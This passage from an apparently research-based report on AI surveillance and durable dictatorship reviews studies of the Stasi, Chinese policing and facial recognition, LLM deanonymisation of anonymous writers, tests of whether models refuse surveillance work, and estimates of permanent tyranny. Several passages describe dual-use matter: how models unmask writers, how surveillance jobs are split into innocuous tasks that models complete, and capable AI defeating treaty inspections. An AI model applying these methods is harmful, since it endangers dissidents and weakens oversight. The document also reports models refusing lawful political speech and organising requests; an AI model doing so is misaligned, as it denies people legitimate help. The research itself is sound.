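The treaty would ban research that makes training cheaper, but enforcing that ban would mean watching researchers more closely. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two major AI models required fewer than eight H100s, too few to come under the treaty's chip monitoring. If AI takes over most research, inspectors will have less reason to watch human experts and more reason to search for hidden computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may also be very difficult to stop highly capable AI from defeating the inspections.

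Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could immediately lower the chip limit for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, and the United States and China could then extend the change. Inspections could spread this way from data centres to private homes without a new treaty. A surveillance ban should therefore set a size below which inspecting a computer requires a warrant, so that legislators would have to vote openly to lower that threshold.

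That boundary could hold as long as dangerous work requires equipment that few people own. If someone could kill millions with a home computer or a kitchen laboratory, Bostrom is probably right that many people would accept far more intrusive surveillance, and legislators could repeal the ban.

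## Observational studies of surveillance, from the Stasi to facial recognition

Governments have run large surveillance systems for decades, though nobody has built Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, and economists and political scientists have measured some of these systems' effects. Because researchers cannot assign surveillance at random, they compare places that had more of it with similar places that had less, or places that got it early with places that got it late. The reliability of each result depends on how similar the places were in other respects.

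### The Stasi's informers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, is the usual benchmark for surveillance without AI. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees, or 0.5% of the population, and 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84%. Together they made up about one person in 75. At the same ratio, a country of 100 million would have 1.3 million employees and informers, about a fifth of the number needed to listen to an hour of everyone's conversation each day.

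The Stasi relied on people who already knew its targets. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi generally turned volunteers away and very rarely forced anyone to inform. It preferred quiet methods, such as spreading damaging stories that contained some truth, to arrests. People it suspected could lose a promotion or a university place, and their relatives often got into trouble too.

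The Stasi's district offices decided how to watch their own territory, although Berlin controlled almost everything else in East Germany. As a result, the share of the population working as active informers ranged from 0.12% in one county to 1.03% in another. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of district borders, reasoning that these neighbours differed mainly in how eagerly their district offices recruited. They then used a survey of East Germans that began in June 1990 and kept following respondents even if they moved.

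People from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and earned less. A one-standard-deviation increase in informer density, a little over a third of the average, lowered monthly income by €84 and increased time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. It also lowered trust by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect, but the survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after East Germany ceased to exist.

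The comparison would be misleading if the two sides of a border differed in some other way. The government drew the districts in 1952 partly to group certain industries together, and historians think the strength of local opposition influenced how many informers the Stasi recruited. Lichter and colleagues adjusted for industry, the intensity of the 1953 uprising and how people had voted in 1933, but the two sides may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

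The study measures how much surveillance harmed society, not how much it protected the regime. East Germany fell in 1989 with its informers still in place, and their density had stayed stable through the 1980s while dissent grew. The regime did last 40 years, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted without the Stasi. It also needed a wall, because the Stasi had not stopped about 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, from leaving between 1949 and 1961.

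Digital surveillance may avoid some of the damage to trust, because no friend or neighbour has to betray anyone. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu Xu, 2020) tested this in a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce trust in other people or the perceived legitimacy of the regime. If that holds outside universities, a modern police state can frighten its citizens with less damage to its economy than East Germany suffered.

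### Surveillance and political arrests

A government that cannot tell its determined opponents from people with milder grievances has to keep both groups quiet, for example by spending more on welfare for everyone. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

Xu tested this across about 3,000 Chinese counties by studying the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system notified the local police, who could stop the journey.

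About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished this phase by 2005, and the other 280 or so finished later. After 2005, security spending in the early group rose by between 3.6% and 11.6% more than in the late group, depending on the statistical method. The central government paid for most of the project, and Xu's figures exclude that spending, so the price of the equipment alone does not explain the difference.

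The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu drew 4,531 usable records of detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US government commission's database of political prisoners. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 extra detentions per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13, so the number of recorded political prisoners almost doubled. That is only about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, where perhaps 330 million people lived. The database surely misses many cases, but the small number also fits Xu's theory that better information lets the police arrest a few carefully chosen people.

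Counties that finished the first phase early spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than the late group. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. If Xu is right about the reason, surveillance makes life worse even for people who never oppose the government, because the government no longer needs to buy their support.

Police might have installed the systems first where they expected trouble, which would make surveillance appear to cause arrests. Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties became camera pilots, and that arrests followed similar trends in pilot and non-pilot counties before the pilots began. Xu's measures are less convincing, because security spending also pays for fighting ordinary crime, and the lists of prisoners come from human-rights organisations, which do not hear of every arrest.

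By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the ministry chose the pilots to demonstrate the system to the rest of the country. If the police had run out of dissidents, surveillance had succeeded, but if people had learned to hide, it was losing its power. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that its effect on everyday obedience in China also weakens as people get used to being watched and reconsider how risky it is to break the rules.

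Governments can punish opponents on a much larger scale without AI if those opponents have already identified themselves. Xu cites research on Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had signed a petition to remove him from office. In 2004 it distributed their names throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use computer program. Their earnings then fell by 5%. AI that could infer political opinions would let a government draw up such a list without waiting for people to sign a petition.

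In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found that torture and political killings tended to rise when a dictatorship's score on an index of digital repression rose. The index combines experts' ratings of six practices: monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and replacing social media with platforms the state controls. By contrast, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin's model of Stalin's terror implies that better information could in principle make a dictatorship less violent.

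Digital tools may help governments choose targets for violence. In Egypt, for example, the government reportedly put software on dissidents' phones to read their files and email and see whom they contacted, then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. But because the index also includes censorship and shutdowns, the general result does not show that monitoring alone leads to more violence.

### Surveillance and protest

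Popular resistance rarely brought down totalitarian regimes by itself, but protest has become a serious danger to autocracies in general. Frantz and colleagues report that between 1946 and 2000, coups brought down about a third of the regimes that fell and protests only 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9% and protests for 23%, the same share as elections. A tool that prevents protests therefore now removes one of the two most common causes of collapse.

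Digital repression seems to prevent some protests. In a typical year, an autocracy had a 58% chance of at least one anti-government protest. Frantz and colleagues estimate that a one-unit increase in their digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered this chance by 4 to 6 percentage points.

Cambodia is one example. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, shut internet cafés in one province and created a "Cyber War Team" to look for opposition online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used force against the protesters, so the example cannot show which method worked.

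The most detailed evidence about AI surveillance comes from China. For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 news-based records of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, along with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They searched the contracts for police purchases of facial recognition. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for instance, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

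Police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after local unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers and put a larger share of recruits in desk jobs rather than on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI replaces human watchers, although the change was gradual and every department still had officers to make arrests.

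Testing whether the purchases reduced unrest is harder. Police buy AI where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather variables to predict when unrest was likely, then checked whether it occurred less often where the police already owned more AI. Weather helps with the prediction because, when unrest breaks out in several parts of China on the same day, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether it also happens in a particular prefecture.

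An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and cameras combined reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the police gained little from video until software could identify the people in it.

These estimates are imprecise. In one version of the main calculation, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Although the weather is random, police departments that buy a lot of AI may also be richer, better organised or more brutal, and those differences could explain the result. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, and adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the result. These findings make it more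 likely that police AI was responsible, but local officials could have tightened control in other ways at the same time.

The result also concerns fairly small events, which local police can often handle, so it does not show that facial recognition could stop a national movement. The blank-paper protests of 2022 spread across much of the country after years of purchases of the technology. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean that China's political stability comes primarily from AI.

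They also found that repression helped pay for better technology. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The government's wish to control its population gave companies in this industry money and data, although economists often expect autocracy to discourage innovation because rulers can seize whatever a company builds.

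### Surveillance and the survival of regimes

Because a government can face fewer protests and still fall, Frantz and colleagues also examined whether digital repression keeps autocracies in power. In their data, 41 autocratic regimes collapsed between 2001 and 2017, an average risk of about 3.7% a year.

In comparisons between regimes, those that scored one unit higher on digital repression had an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-unit increase would raise an average regime's chance of surviving for 20 years from 47% to 62%, and for a century from 2% to 9%, but its chance of surviving for 1,000 years would remain practically zero.

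But digital repression may not have caused the difference. Frantz and colleagues found that when a given regime increased its digital repression, the effect on its risk of collapse was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The difference between regimes was also not statistically significant under two other standard methods. Well-organised dictatorships may be better at both digital repression and staying in power.

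Individual cases vary. Tunisia's regime had one of the highest average scores in the data, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Belarus had one of the lowest, and its regime was still in power when the data ended in 2017.

Surveillance may still protect regimes despite these findings. With only 41 collapses to study, researchers could easily miss a real effect. The index may also obscure one, because a government can score high by cutting off the internet, which makes its citizens harder to watch. But survival is the outcome that matters most for the claim that surveillance could make a regime permanent, and the evidence that surveillance affects survival is much weaker than the evidence that it affects arrests or protests.

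### Exports of surveillance technology

A government can buy these tools without having an AI industry of its own. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import it, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no such pattern in imports of American AI or other advanced Chinese technology, so close trade ties with China are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

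The purchases coincide with a broader decline in the quality of the importing country's institutions, but this does not show that they cause it. A president who plans to weaken the courts may buy facial recognition as part of the same plan, and might weaken the courts just as much without it.

Companies outside China also sell surveillance technology to authoritarian governments. Frantz and colleagues mention reports that private Israeli companies sold spying software to several, including those of Angola, Bahrain and Kazakhstan. If one exporting country banned such sales, buyers could turn to another, so export controls would work better if the main exporting countries agreed on them.

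Few of the importing countries are likely to lead in AGI, so surveillance exports matter less for permanent rule than for how long ordinary autocracies last. They also matter in weak democracies, where an elected government could use imported surveillance against its opponents before the next election.

### The police data platform in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities use surveillance against the Uyghurs as a group. The regional police developed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which officials justify on security grounds. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, it combines biometric and medical data, utility records, locations and digital communications, and connects to databases of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras that supply it use software designed to recognise Uyghurs. Officials can also enter information about people's religious lives, such as a donation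 to a mosque.

The platform collects information with advanced technology but uses it crudely. Investigators found that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined whom the authorities detained. The indicators of criminality were often arbitrary and included emotions and changes in facial expression. By any normal standard, such a system would produce an enormous number of false positives.

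The calibration dilemma did not prevent mass detention in Xinjiang, where the authorities were willing to detain people for ordinary religious behaviour and had enough police and camps to do it.

Nobody has measured how much of this repression depended on the platform, which operated alongside the camps and a large police force. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaked material, investigations and witnesses. The authorities could have persecuted the Uyghurs without the platform, as other governments persecuted minorities long before computers, but it probably made it easier to monitor people outside the camps.

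### Surveillance systems in current use

All the measurements of surveillance's effects on arrests, protests and regimes predate today's language models. Xu's data on prisoners end in 2017, and Beraja and colleagues' data on Chinese contracts end in 2019. The software in those contracts could match a face to a name but could not infer a person's opinion of the government from their messages. Newer systems might therefore have much larger effects, and no comparable study has measured them.

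More recent evidence describes what governments have installed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* examines six AI systems, mostly using sources gathered in July and August 2025. One is the Xinjiang platform, and the table shows the other five.

| System | Who uses it | Purpose | Limits on its use | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sfera | Moscow's metro and police | Paying fares by facial recognition; identifying protesters | A 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement | Expanding |
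| Live facial recognition vans | 13 British police forces | Finding suspects in public places | A patchwork of recommendations | Expanding |
| Flock Safety cameras | Police, businesses and residents in more than 6,000 US cities | Reading vehicle licence plates | Police must record a reason for each search | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | City of Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Audits for bias | Abandoned |
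| Lavender | Israeli military in Gaza | Recommending people as targets | Analysts are supposed to check each target | Reportedly no longer in use |

Sfera shows how a government can turn a convenient service into a political tool. The city introduced it to modernise payments on the metro. By 2022, the police had used it to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, before any protest had taken place. These arrests resemble the early intervention that Amodei fears, but because these people had already protested, the police did not have to infer their private opinions.

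In the United States, businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the licence-plate data that their Flock cameras collect, and they face weaker oversight than the police. Informal sharing arrangements have given federal agencies ways around state laws that restrict the use of such data. Police officers often enter only vague reasons for their searches, which makes the records nearly useless to auditors, and Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system. A ban that covered only government-owned cameras would miss most of this network, so an effective ban would also have to restrict what agencies may obtain from private owners.

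Human review can be just as weak. The Israeli military says that analysts verify whether Lavender's targets meet the requirements of international law. Investigative reports found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was male. Lavender is used to choose military targets, not to control a domestic population, but the same could happen wherever software produces names faster than people can examine them. Requiring an officer to approve each arrest would offer little protection if the officer had only 20 seconds to decide.

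Amsterdam is the encouraging case because the city abandoned SlimmeCheck after a series of audits. During testing, developers had found that the system was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. Auditors could examine the system, and officials were willing to give it up. Both conditions are more common in democracies, though the spread of face-scanning vans in Britain and licence-plate cameras in the United States shows that democracy does not guarantee them.

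The six cases cannot show how common such failures are. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English, and they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that might prevent them for later work. They did not measure whether any of the systems reduced protest or helped a government stay in power. The cases do show that police in an autocracy have used facial recognition against protesters, and that some democracies are building networks that a future government could use similarly.

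### How long it would take to observe permanence

Researchers can compare arrests and protests across Chinese counties, but even a perfect study of these counties could not show whether surveillance makes a regime permanent. All the counties have the same national government, and no county can overthrow it alone, so researchers cannot observe some leaving Communist Party rule while others stay.

Comparing countries would avoid this problem, but governments that buy surveillance differ from those that do not. Some buy it because they are in trouble and already more likely to fall, which makes surveillance look less effective than it is. Others can afford it because they are rich and secure, which makes it look more effective than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

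Kuran argues that opposition can stay hidden, so a few quiet years are also a poor guide to the next few decades. East Germany was relatively stable through most of the 1960s and 1970s, and an observer in 1975 could have concluded that the Stasi had solved the regime's problems.

Researchers could settle part of the question by waiting. Suppose that 50 autocracies adopted comprehensive AI surveillance, each had the same constant risk of collapse, and none collapsed. After about nine years, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the risk was low enough to give each regime at least even odds of lasting a century. They would have to wait about 86 years to conclude the same about a millennium.

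## Experiments on what AI can infer and how people behave when watched

Experiments can test whether AI can work out who people are and what they think from what they write, and whether people hold back when they believe the government is watching. Both are steps in the argument that AI surveillance could help a regime last for centuries, a conclusion that experiments cannot test. None of the experiments below studied a real opposition movement, so their participants differ from the people a police state would look for.

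### Inferring personal traits

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had nine language models infer eight traits of 520 Reddit users from their public comments: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of birth and current location. GPT-4 did best, getting 85.5% of the traits right on its first guess. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%). It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took far less time.

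The models often used details that a writer would not consider revealing. In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers commonly make them. After a commercial anonymisation tool deleted every place name it could find, GPT-4 still identified the location 55% of the time, down from 86%.

The researchers produced the correct answers by reading the comments and recording what they could work out. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could nearly match a careful human reader, but not that it could discover what such a reader would miss. Political opinion was not among the eight traits, so the experiment also does not show whether AI could draw up Amodei's list of silent opponents. Researchers would struggle to test that because frightened people hide their real opinions, and a government would face the same problem.

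### Putting names to anonymous writing

Organisers who write under false names face a more immediate danger from AI that can identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. At that price, 100 million attempts would cost $100 million to $400 million, which a large state could afford.

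The newest models can sometimes identify a writer from one text without searching for anything. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews that a 2020 machine-learning conference had never published. The model named the reviewer in 55% of 15,136 cases. It also gave the correct username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments, although the police would still have to connect the username to a person.

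Fable 5.2 was good at identifying people whose writing it had probably seen in training. It identified the writer of 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there. A well-known dissident writer is therefore much easier to recognise than a factory worker who has never posted.

The model's reported confidence helps separate good answers from guesses. It was at least 25% for about a quarter of the recent public texts, and 87% of the answers on those texts were right. If the police ran a million similar texts through the model and kept only answers with at least that confidence, they would have about 250,000 identifications, roughly 32,000 of them wrong. That should be far too many errors for a court, but a secret police force might accept them when deciding whom to question.

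Most of these tests used people who are easier to identify than a careful organiser. The Hacker News users, for example, had published their real names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The best AI agents identified the person behind 47% to 48% of these interviews. But in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and released, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because they had no list of participants' names to check against.

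These results could also understate what a government can do, because it has access to more than the public internet. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, a 2026 study, comes closer to a security agency's position. It simulates an AI company that holds some users' past conversations and tries to recognise the same users when they return anonymously. Searching among more than 40,000 conversations, the simulated company linked at least one to the right person for 50% to 75% of users in one data set and about 10% in another. At the setting that produced these results, it also accepted 10% of false matches, so a government would need further checks before acting on them. A government that can order a website to hand over its account records might not need to infer who the users are.

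Organisers can use AI to disguise their writing, but this helps only if the police never see the original. In a test by Desai and colleagues, paraphrasing Reddit comments reduced another model's success from 17% to 10%. With a more thorough method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), AI agents identified between 0 and 7 of 53 interview transcripts, compared with 26 to 40 after standard redaction.

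Writing less also helps people avoid being identified, though it makes strangers harder to recruit. Lermen and colleagues divided Reddit users' posts about films into two parts, as if each user had two accounts, and asked AI to match them. When set so that 90% of its answers were correct, the AI matched 3% of users whose two parts had only one film in common, and 48% of those with ten or more in common.

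### From a test pool to a whole population

Searching a whole country is harder than searching a small test pool, because more people resemble the target. In another test, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's Hacker News account. With 1,000 accounts to choose from, their system found the right account for 68% of these people at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of its answers were correct. With 89,000 accounts, it found 55%. They project that it would find about 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million, but the second projection extends the trend to a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any they tested.

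The police would rarely need to search 100 million people. If an anonymous post describes working conditions at a particular factory, they can start with its employees. When investigators have a lead like this, the results for small pools may be a better guide than the projections, which may be more relevant to searches without a lead.

A second difficulty is that most searches of a population have no correct match. Everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account, whereas most citizens have not written any of the posts police are investigating. Using a different set of Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that AI could still find at least 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match. Organisers were equally rare in the earlier example of false alarms.

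That estimate requires an extremely low error rate. For nine in ten answers to be correct, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who had no true match. The experiment included about 5,000 such people, too few to measure a rate that low. A single false match among them would have implied that about 96% of the system's answers would be wrong when true matches are this rare. The experiment is good evidence that AI can match accounts in a pool of thousands, but it does not show whether AI can pick out a few authors from a whole population without naming many innocent people.

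### Self-censorship

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether thinking about government monitoring makes people less willing to express minority views. The 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. A subtle prompt in the survey reminded some of them of surveillance. Stoycheff then compared how willing participants were to give their opinion, depending on whether they thought others agreed with them.

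According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, most of the study's participants supported or tolerated surveillance. When these people felt watched, they spoke out more if they thought they were in the majority and less if they thought they were in the minority. The effect was weaker among those who only tolerated surveillance.

This could help a government that makes its opponents look few, because those opponents would then become even quieter. The same pressure might work against the government if people came to believe most others opposed it. That would fit Kuran's account of how revolutions can surprise everyone, although an experiment about one Facebook post cannot show that this happens in a revolution.

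The participants also risked very little. Someone who could go to prison for a comment should have a stronger reason to stay silent. But committed organisers have already accepted risks that most people avoid, so a reminder of surveillance might affect them less. The experiment is more informative about the ordinary people a movement needs to attract than about its leaders. Xu's survey experiment with Chinese students, in which surveillance discouraged civic participation, comes closer to life under an autocracy, but it did not test actual decisions about whether to join a protest either.

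### Public support in China

Governments can also maintain surveillance because people approve of it. In 2014 China's government published a plan for a social credit system, which rewards or punishes people and businesses according to their conduct. Surveys have found considerable support for the system in China, though foreign critics see it as a tool of repression. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) tested whether people supported the system partly because they did not know how the government could use it.

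*Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, describes an experiment with 750 college students in three Chinese regions. Telling students about the social credit system's repressive potential reduced support for it by 12%. Telling them that the system helped maintain social order did not increase support, perhaps because they had already heard this from the government. Of 650 state-media reports that the researchers analysed, only 2.8% included anything negative about the system.

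Xu and colleagues also surveyed 2,028 Chinese internet users and found more support among those who learned about the system from state media. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who already trust the government may pay more attention to its media.

The experiment suggests that a government has a reason to hide the repressive side of surveillance, although hiding it also weakens the deterrent. A ruler could try to hide it from most people and still deter likely opponents by praising the system on television while the police privately warn those opponents.

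The experiment shows that information can change opinions about surveillance, but not that it would lead anyone to protest. A student who stops supporting social credit may not have turned against the Communist Party, and is still far from joining an organised opposition. Students may also have hidden some of their disapproval from the researchers, in which case support fell by more than the experiment measured.

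### Whether AI models refuse to help

A government that relies on commercial AI could be hindered if the models refuse to help. Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, including building a system of mass surveillance and repression. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

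When Hall instead asked for routine changes to existing software, all five models complied with almost every request, even though the surrounding code made the software's authoritarian purpose obvious. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. These results also cover disinformation and other abuses of power, so they are not refusal rates for surveillance alone.

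*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) tested the public web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, including nearly all of those about cameras, sensors and other physical equipment. It helped much less often with requests to plan automated monitoring of people.

The two tests used different kinds of requests, which may explain why this result differs from GPT-5.4's perfect record on Hall's direct requests. Some of Hussain and Vincent's requests, such as designing a camera network, could have come from an ordinary security company. Hussain and Vincent also chose their requests to show the range of possible answers, so 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance. The tests suggest that models are better at refusing requests with an openly repressive aim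 than requests for the technical work that aim requires.

A government can divide surveillance work into tasks that look harmless. Hussain and Vincent report that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug software that searched social media for human-rights demonstrations and was meant to send the results to the Chinese authorities.

Models also rarely refuse to identify anonymous writers. Desai and colleagues found that even the two models that refused most often did so for fewer than 2% of texts. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, correct identifications fell from 75% to 22% on the transcripts they tested. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. Whoever runs the system could read the search records or leave out the instruction.

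Refusals can also obstruct the opposition. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about foreign countries. They also refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests for help with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

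The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether models would write politically critical flyers and poems. On average, models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive governments and 14% of requests about freer countries. The people with most reason to criticise their government may therefore get less help doing so.

None of these tests shows how a model would respond after a security agency had changed its instructions or retrained it. A large state can train its own model, or download an existing one and remove its refusals, while a small police department may have to use whatever a company sells. Training commercial models to refuse would therefore probably restrain small police departments more than large states.

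## Probability estimates and expert surveys

No dictatorship has ever become permanent, so nobody can calculate the probability of a permanent one from past cases. Caplan and 80,000 Hours have each guessed at it, and most discussions of the subject draw on one of those guesses.

### Caplan's 5%

In his 2008 chapter, Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He admits that the figure involves guesswork. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease during those 1,000 years, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents remain free to choose and 10% if governments heavily regulate their choices.

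The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the world unites under one government, which changes it by a factor of 250. The figures also imply that Caplan put the chance of world government at no more than 20%, since a 20% chance multiplied by the 25% risk under such a government already gives the whole 5%.

By December 2024, 145 people on the public forecasting site Metaculus had given a combined probability of 6% on a similar question, *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* Multiplying that by Caplan's 25% gives 1.5%, but this is only a rough guide because a government could rule 80% of humanity while other countries survived, and Caplan's 25% covers 1,000 years, not 75.

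Caplan's 5% estimate has little to do with surveillance. He doubted that telescreens would make totalitarianism last longer, and 80,000 Hours introduces him in a later interview as sceptical that AI will bring extreme, rapid change. Quoting his estimate as the probability that AI surveillance leads to permanent tyranny would be a mistake.

### 80,000 Hours' 0.3%

80,000 Hours published its own estimate in October 2024. It covers roughly the next century and multiplies three guesses:

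- There is a 25% chance that AI and other technologies make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself.
- If so, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries.
- If someone tries, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is about 0.3%. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three inputs and invites readers to substitute their own. The table shows how the product changes with different inputs.

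| Assumptions | Possible | Someone tries | Succeeds | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours' own figures | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Success is as likely as not | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3.1% |
| The technology almost certainly arrives | 90% | 25% | 5% | 1.1% |
| The technology almost certainly arrives and someone probably tries | 90% | 75% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Every input is half as large | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.04% |
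| Every input is twice as large | 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |

There are good reasons to raise the first two inputs. In August 2025, Forethought cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make entrenchment feasible once people can align it. If they are right, 25% looks low unless alignment is likely to fail. Expectations have also risen since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its panel raised its forecasts of how much AI will affect society by 2040. Forethought also considers it fairly likely that someone would attempt entrenchment, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves or their ideology.

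The 5% chance of success is harder to judge. It appears to treat all attempts as a single attempt. If five groups tried during the century, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 23%, and the overall risk would be 1.4%. 80,000 Hours chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the figure can't be used to argue that resistance is unnecessary.

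The calculation may also leave out 80,000 Hours' own "one country is lost" scenario, because a regime ruling only one country might not need a decisive advantage over its rivals. Including such regimes would raise the figure.

### Why the two estimates do not conflict

Caplan's 5% estimate covers a period ten times as long as 80,000 Hours' 0.3%. If the risk were the same in every century, 5% over 1,000 years would be about 0.5% per century, close to the 80,000 Hours figure. Caplan's estimate also requires the regime to last only 1,000 years, but an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile reported it as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" within 1,000 years and called the real risk much lower.

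This similarity is not evidence that either number is right, because the two estimates cover different risks. Caplan expected little from AI and estimated the risk from a world government, while 80,000 Hours estimated the risk from AI with or without one. If both were right, the combined risk would be higher than either estimate but lower than their sum.

### Forecasts of coups and democratic decline

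More recent forecasts mostly concern events that could come before a permanent regime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and superforecasters, people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests, how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median answer was that this number will hardly change. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will also become authoritarian. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

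Turning this into an overall probability requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of its panel, the experts predicted on average that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled the "rapid" scenario. That figure is not the probability of rapid progress, although the institute first reported it as a probability and corrected its report after readers objected.

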